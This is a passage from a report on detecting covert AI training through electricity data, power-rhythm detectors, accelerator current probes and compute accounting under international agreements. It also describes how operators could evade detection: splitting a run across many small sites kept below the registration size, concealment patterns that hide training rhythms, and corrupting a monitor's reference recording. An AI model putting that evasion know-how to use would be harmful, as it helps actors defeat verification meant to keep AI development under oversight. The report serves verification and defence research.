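Utilities already find loads of this size. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850,000 MWh a year, and Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kW. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of the grid with the total on customers' meters and cut the theft by more than 80 percent. But a data center that paid for its power would leave no gap between the two figures, so the utility would have to recognize it from its pattern of use.

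Some ordinary buildings also run around the clock and would cause false alarms. In a sample of metered buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, 6 of 796 had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share held for all 492,000 such buildings in the US, inspectors would have to rule out about 3,700. A model of the national building stock gives an estimate of only about eight. The sample comes mostly from campuses, so the true number is uncertain, but even 3,700 would be manageable.

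Searching for sudden changes in power produces more false alarms. In tests on one building's supply, a detector caught at least 98 percent of the times a simulated 16-chip site switched on, with 0.5 to 2.5 false alarms a week. On the campus's main supply, where the total load was about 20 times larger, it did no better than chance.

Parshall also tested a detector for the regular pulse in power that training produces, with a target of one false alarm a day. In most tests it came close to that target, but in a few it raised 6 to 13 times as many, because other loads had changed since the detector was set up. The US has roughly 200,000 feeders, the lines that carry power from local substations, so monitoring them all would produce roughly 200,000 false alarms a day even at the target rate. This detector is therefore better suited to checking a suspected site than to searching the whole country.

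Grid data can't directly reveal a small site that shares a meter with a much larger electricity user. Parshall therefore estimates how many random inspections it would take to find at least one. If there are N possible locations and k hidden sites, the number needed for a 95 percent chance is about

N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k)).

Parshall counts about 235,000 US locations that could host a 16-chip site. A training run of 10^26 operations would need about 130 such sites for two years. Under the formula, finding that run would take about 5,400 inspections over that period, or 2,700 a year. The federal workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Smaller runs are harder to find because they use fewer sites. Finding a run of 10^25 operations would take about 24,000 inspections a year.

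These counts assume that grid data finds every site except those hidden behind a much larger user, and that inspectors recognize any site they visit. But a simple screen for sustained rises in monthly electricity use missed 17 to 26 percent of the sites it was supposed to catch. If inspectors also failed to recognize half the sites they visited, the counts would roughly quadruple. Finding the larger run would still be feasible, at about 11,000 inspections a year, but finding the smaller one would take more than 90,000.

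The study also assumes that authorities can trust the meter data, which might not be true in a rival country. It leaves out off-grid power, so its methods would not have measured most of xAI's early supply in Memphis. This gap matters less for large plants than for small ones, because other records and images can reveal large plants.

### Training spread over many small sites

In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model and exchanges updates with the others only occasionally, so the sites can be far apart and use ordinary internet connections. Ansari warns that if these methods keep improving, large training runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade.

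Rahman, who works at MIRI, simulated a developer that keeps every site below the size at which it would have to register. Splitting up the work wastes some computing, and a small site can't hold a very large model. The simulator accounts for both:

useful compute = operations performed × efficiency of distributed training × penalty for model size

The table lists the cheapest hardware that would reach three legal or proposed thresholds. The last column gives an estimate of how much computing an ordinary data center would need to produce an equally good model.

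| Threshold | Operations | Hardware cost | Ordinary training for an equal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^24 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman concludes that distributed training could cross every existing threshold and produce models as capable as those at the current frontier. The claim about thresholds has better support than the claim about capability. The $3.8 billion run would produce a model equivalent to one trained in the ordinary way with about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which is roughly Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023. Rahman says this measure is too pessimistic for models only moderately smaller than ideal, but this model would be far smaller than ideal.

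The largest run of this kind so far, which trained a model called Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 1/200 of SB 53's threshold. Rahman's efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, so they are much less certain for thousands of sites. Reaching 10^26 operations takes about 4,700 sites in Rahman's simulation, but 130 to 300 in Parshall's modified version, which has faster connections. If Rahman's number is right, such a run would be harder for the developer to carry out and easier for inspectors to find.

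The costs also assume that the developer can train for about two years. A run that takes too long is overtaken by a later one with better chips, better methods and more money, so the longest run worth starting lasts about

1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of software + growth rate of spending).

Rahman gets a limit of two years by assuming that an international agreement has slowed all three. At recent growth rates, the limit is about four and a half months, so a developer would need more than five times as much hardware to perform as many operations as in a two-year run.

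Small sites are even less practical for the largest runs developers may attempt. A run on 2.5 million H100 equivalents, the size Epoch AI's earlier trend implied for 2027, would need more than 150,000 sites of 16 chips. Developers could instead link large data centers. Rahman cites a proposal to join 23 of them, with a total draw of 10 GW. Analysts could still find each one by satellite, but they would underestimate the largest possible run if they sized the data centers separately.

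Distributed training is therefore a bigger problem for enforcing low thresholds, such as the draft agreement's, than for finding today's frontier sites. Energy records would have to be combined with other evidence, such as the chip tracking that Scher and Thiergart favor. Rahman also recommends a chip registry, but notes that current chips lack the hardware to verify their location. Rewards for whistleblowers could start sooner, and would work better against a scattered operation because it needs more people to install and maintain its equipment.

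## Detecting AI training with a power meter

An agreement might limit training but let developers keep serving customers. Inspectors who found a large data center would then still have to work out which of the two its computers were doing. Power readings could help, because training makes a site's demand rise and fall in a regular rhythm.

### Why training leaves a mark

Training repeats a cycle, called an iteration, many thousands of times. In each iteration, the accelerators process separate batches of data and then exchange results, so that they all update the model in the same way. None can start the next iteration until the exchange is finished, so they all compute and pause at the same time. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an Nvidia H100's power use falls by 80 percent within milliseconds when the exchange begins. It gives the example of a training load that draws 35 MW while computing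 and 7 MW while exchanging results.

Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, put the usual rhythm of power use during training at about one cycle per second, with computing taking up 55 to 80 percent of each cycle. Measurements of real training jobs cited in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) range from one cycle per second to one every few tens of seconds.

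Researchers disagree about the shape of the swing. In Ko and Zhu's model, power falls by about 30 percent during the exchange, much less than in the H100 example. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes the exchange as a brief spike instead of a dip. A detector can use either pattern as long as it repeats, but a shallower swing is harder to pick out.

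The swings are visible from outside mainly because the accelerators move in step. Suppose each of 10,000 accelerators swings by 300 watts. If they swing together, the site's demand changes by

10,000 × 300 W = 3 MW.

If each swings at its own time, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical swing is only about

√10,000 × 300 W = 30 kW.

Serving customers is closer to the second case. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes accelerators switching between reading prompts (high power), generating answers (lower power), and waiting. Requests arrive at irregular times, so the site's total demand rises and falls at irregular intervals.

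### What a monthly bill can't show

A monthly bill shows only total energy. Suppose one site draws a constant 25 MW, and another draws 35 MW for 64 percent of each second and 7 MW for the rest. Both average about 25 MW, so over a 30-day month each uses

25 MW × 720 hours = 18,000 MWh.

To tell them apart, a meter needs more than two readings per cycle. A meter that takes one reading a second would show a rhythm of 0.9 cycles per second as a slow wave that repeats every ten seconds. Many meters also average the power between readings. Averaging over τ seconds reduces a wave of f cycles per second to this fraction of its real size:

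sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)

If power draw rises and falls once per second, averaging the readings over half a second leaves 64 percent of the swing, and averaging over a full second removes it.

Grid operators already have instruments that are fast enough. Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, note that measurement units on transmission grids commonly report 30 or 60 times a second. The utility Dominion used a year of such readings to trace a power swing that repeated every 2.5 seconds. The swing came from computing work, though engineers had first mistaken it for a grid stability problem.

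Slower readings can still help if one training job runs in step across several sites. Chaudhary and colleagues simulated a grid with three AI data centers and used ordinary one-second utility readings to measure how much of the variation in power the sites shared. If N sites are all correlated with each other to the same degree, ρ, their index is

(1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N.

The index is 0.33 for three independent sites and 0.87 for three sites with a correlation of 0.8. A high value could help reveal a large training run that a developer had spread over linked data centers. But shared cooling patterns can also raise the index, and the researchers designed it to protect the grid, so a high value would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of training.

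### Tracking a rhythm that drifts

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a power meter on a whole data center could detect a hidden training run. It uses simulated power readings because companies keep real ones private. One main job uses 90 percent of the simulated site's AI power, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The main job is either training a model or serving customers, and the detector must classify it from five minutes of readings.

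Iterations in a real training run vary in length. Each one lasts until the slowest accelerator finishes, and overheating or a congested network can slow the whole run for hours. A test for a peak at one fixed frequency can therefore miss the run.

Kimpson and colleagues instead adapted a tracking method from sonar. It cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. In each frame it measures how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then looks for a path through the frames that stays on strong frequencies without jumping around, and gives the best path this score:

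score = (total prominence along the path − number of frequency steps) ÷ number of frames

Prominence is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the power at a frequency to the median power in that frame. A training run leaves a bright line in the spectrogram that the path can follow even as the line drifts in frequency, while serving leaves only scattered bright spots. In one example, serving scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91 set for a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

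At that threshold, the tracker detected at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them. The fixed-frequency test did almost as well when the rhythm was perfectly steady, but its detection rate fell to 59 percent when the rhythm drifted slightly and to 23 percent when it drifted more.

The tracker worked well with as few as two readings a second if the meter averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, it caught only a third of the runs. But a meter that filtered out fast variation before taking readings would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the full range of rhythms.

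### A full day of readings

A 1 percent false-alarm rate is too high for continuous use. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so an honest site would set off about three alarms a day. For longer observations, Kimpson and colleagues combine the evidence. For each period, they estimate p, the share of honest periods that would score at least as high, and convert it into a multiplier:

multiplier = 1 ÷ (2√p)

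The multiplier is 5 when p is 0.01 and 0.5 when p is 1. The test raises an alarm once the product of all the multipliers passes 1,000. Five periods in a row with p at 0.01 would trigger it, because 5^5 = 3,125, but ordinary periods usually lower the product. The test is designed to give a false alarm in no more than 0.1 percent of runs, however long the meter operates. In the simulation, 3 of 2,000 honest days set it off, which is consistent with that target.

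Operators can make training harder to detect, though they can lose compute by doing so. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds of concealment at 46 settings, and the tracker caught at least 95 percent of five-minute recordings in 43 of them. The most effective concealment they tried hid 73 percent of five-minute periods. The combined test caught 44 percent of runs concealed this way within an hour and 87 percent within a day. Nearly all of the remaining runs would have gone undetected however long the meter operated.

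In one experiment, training a model to the same standard with that concealment took 93 percent more compute. A developer with a fixed number of accelerators would therefore need almost twice as long, which would be a serious handicap in a race with rivals. A government with plenty of compute might accept the delay. The estimate is uncertain for frontier models because the model in the experiment had only 30 million parameters.

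These detection rates depend on how realistic the simulation is. Its training pattern follows published measurements, but the researchers devised the serving pattern and have not checked it against real data. Real sites may also have harmless loads with a rhythm similar to training. Large batches of routine AI work can repeat in a regular cycle, and the researchers found that an accelerator's power controls can produce a slow oscillation. Inspectors would need to learn each site's normal patterns before trusting an alarm.

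Detecting a rhythm also does not show how large a training run is, which matters if an agreement allows small runs and bans large ones. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much hidden computing could have occurred.

### Measuring a single accelerator

A probe on a single accelerator records much more detail than a meter on the whole site. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. Taking 10 million readings a second, they made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

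Rahman and Tajdari had achieved similar accuracy with an accelerator's built-in sensors, but an operator who controls the software could falsify those readings. An external probe avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp's improved classifier, tested against four kinds of disguise, detected at least 99 percent of training in three cases and 48 to 88 percent in the fourth. An extra rule raised detection in the fourth case to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

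A classifier like this needs examples of forbidden work, and a new disguise might not resemble them. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead trained a monitor only on permitted work, so that it would flag everything else. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 and fitted an isolation forest to periods when the GPU was processing prompts, generating answers or idle. This model repeatedly splits the recordings at random. Unusual recordings are separated from the rest after fewer splits, so they get a higher anomaly score.

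The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. For continuous use, it raised an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. On the test day, it caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within 3.0 seconds. In 47 of those cases, however, an alarm was already on when the episode began.

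The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the accelerator was busy for only about half an hour of that time, so the rate for a busy one is still very uncertain. Even one false alarm per accelerator every 8.8 hours would be too many at a large site. The 1 GW site in the earlier calculation had about 341,000 accelerators, which would set off nearly 39,000 false alarms an hour at that rate. Inspectors would have to combine readings or monitor only a sample of the accelerators.

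An alarm shows only that the work differs from what the operator declared. Kimpson's monitor, for example, was in alarm almost constantly during undeclared non-AI work. He compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but does not establish a violation.

### When the reference recording is wrong

The monitor's reliability depends on its reference recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recording, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 percent of idle time. This made the monitor useless, but inspectors would notice the problem immediately.

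A corrupt reference recording is more dangerous. If the accelerator trains a model during the recording, the monitor can treat training as normal. It then misses hidden training and raises no alarms on permitted work, so it appears to be working. An honest mistake can have the same effect. In one test, Kimpson used idle periods to set the alarm threshold but left them out of the examples of normal work. The threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

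Inspectors would therefore need to witness the recording and know what is running at the time. They would also need to record on several days, because a monitor using a short reference recording from a single day wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. Finally, they should test the monitor with known examples of training, including some that closely resemble the permitted work, because a monitor that passes an easy test can still miss harder cases.

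### What a working scheme needs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) explains how the two sides could come to trust the meters. They would agree on a simple, open design. The operator would check the devices for anything designed for spying or sabotage, and the inspectors would seal them and return to look for tampering. The inspectors would also need access to the site to confirm that the meters covered all of its power.

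A few ordinary electricity meters could cover a whole data center, whereas monitoring every accelerator in the world would take millions of new devices. Meters on racks or servers would be a compromise. They would also avoid measuring at the grid connection, where the signal may be weaker after passing through the site's power equipment.

The operator would have to declare its work as well, so that inspectors had something to compare with the readings. In what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, inspectors add up the hours that accelerators were active and check whether the declared work explains them:

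hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Suppose 10,000 accelerators run for 30 days, a total of 7.2 million accelerator-hours. Each can perform 1.8 × 10^19 operations an hour, and the operator declares 4.32 × 10^25 operations. If inspectors assume 40 percent utilization, the declared work explains

4.32 × 10^25 ÷ (1.8 × 10^19 × 0.4) = 6 million hours.

The other 1.2 million hours could have gone to hidden work. But an honest operator with only 33 percent utilization would have used all 7.2 million hours on the declared work. Inspectors could therefore accuse an operator that was only inefficient, unless they had a good estimate of the utilization its equipment could achieve.

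They would also need to confirm that the declared work took place. They could, for example, rerun random parts of it on a small computing cluster that both sides have secured. The cluster would need access to code, data and model weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

Power readings can reveal confidential information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which physical signals from hardware revealed a model's design, and sometimes its weights. A meter that samples the whole site a few times a second probably reveals much less than a fast probe on each accelerator, which is a good reason to use the slower meter where it is adequate. Baker and colleagues suggest following the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors read device logs at the site while the owner watches. The meters could stay disconnected from the internet, and inspectors could take away only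 the information both sides agreed to share.

Even a good power meter would be safer to rely on alongside other evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations. People inside a company may know why it trained a model and whether its declarations are true, which power readings cannot establish.

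### Power metering among other methods

Baker and colleagues list external sensors, such as power meters, as one of six largely independent layers of verification. The others are security features built into chips, devices that inspect the data passing between chips, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. They expect that the technical layers could be evaded until researchers make substantial progress, while whistleblower programs and interviews could start with relatively little preparation.

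Scher and Thiergart thought a determined government could fool inspectors who relied on power readings alone. They thought the method would be more robust if inspectors first used temporary access to the operator's code to record a baseline. Kimpson's experiment supports that idea, but it covered only one accelerator and operators who did not adapt to the monitor. Scher and Thiergart saw more promise in limiting the data connections between small groups of accelerators, so that each group could answer text prompts but could not efficiently join a large training run.

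In April 2026, Ansari judged power monitoring ready for rough detection of large computing loads and said it might soon identify AI work when combined with other signals. He noted that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training gave false alarms. The experiments later that year began to measure this, but only with simulated sites and single accelerators.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that many measures recur. A government could use power meters alongside satellite images, chip tracking and inspections.

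Detecting training would not catch every risk from AI. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that models increasingly gain abilities after training, for example by spending more compute on each answer or by working as agents with tools. A meter that correctly identified a site as serving customers would miss those gains.

### Could a contract or tariff require the meter?

No existing power contract or utility tariff is known to require a meter for checking whether a site is training AI. Some grid rules require similar measurements to keep the grid stable. Southern Company, a utility group in the southeastern US, limits how much a site's power may swing at different frequencies. The limit is 10 MW between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second, the range that includes most training rhythms. The Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central US, plans to require higher-resolution recorders, according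 to Cheerla and Yogarathnam.

A utility service agreement would be the most natural place to require a verification meter, because the utility already measures the site's demand. The agreement could specify at least two readings a second, or more if the meter filters them, along with seals and access for inspectors. A nuclear power purchase agreement would work less well, because the seller usually delivers to the public grid and has no equipment at the data center. For a site with an on-site gas plant, the requirement would have to go in the contract with the plant's owner, or in a permit or lease.

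A utility could collect fast power readings for grid reliability as part of its ordinary business, but using them to enforce an AI agreement would probably require a new law or the operator's consent. A developer could volunteer a site for a trial, as Baker and colleagues suggest. Kimpson and colleagues plan to test their method on real training across many accelerators but do not yet have the equipment. Until someone runs such a test, a contract could require the meter, but penalizing a company on its readings alone would be premature.
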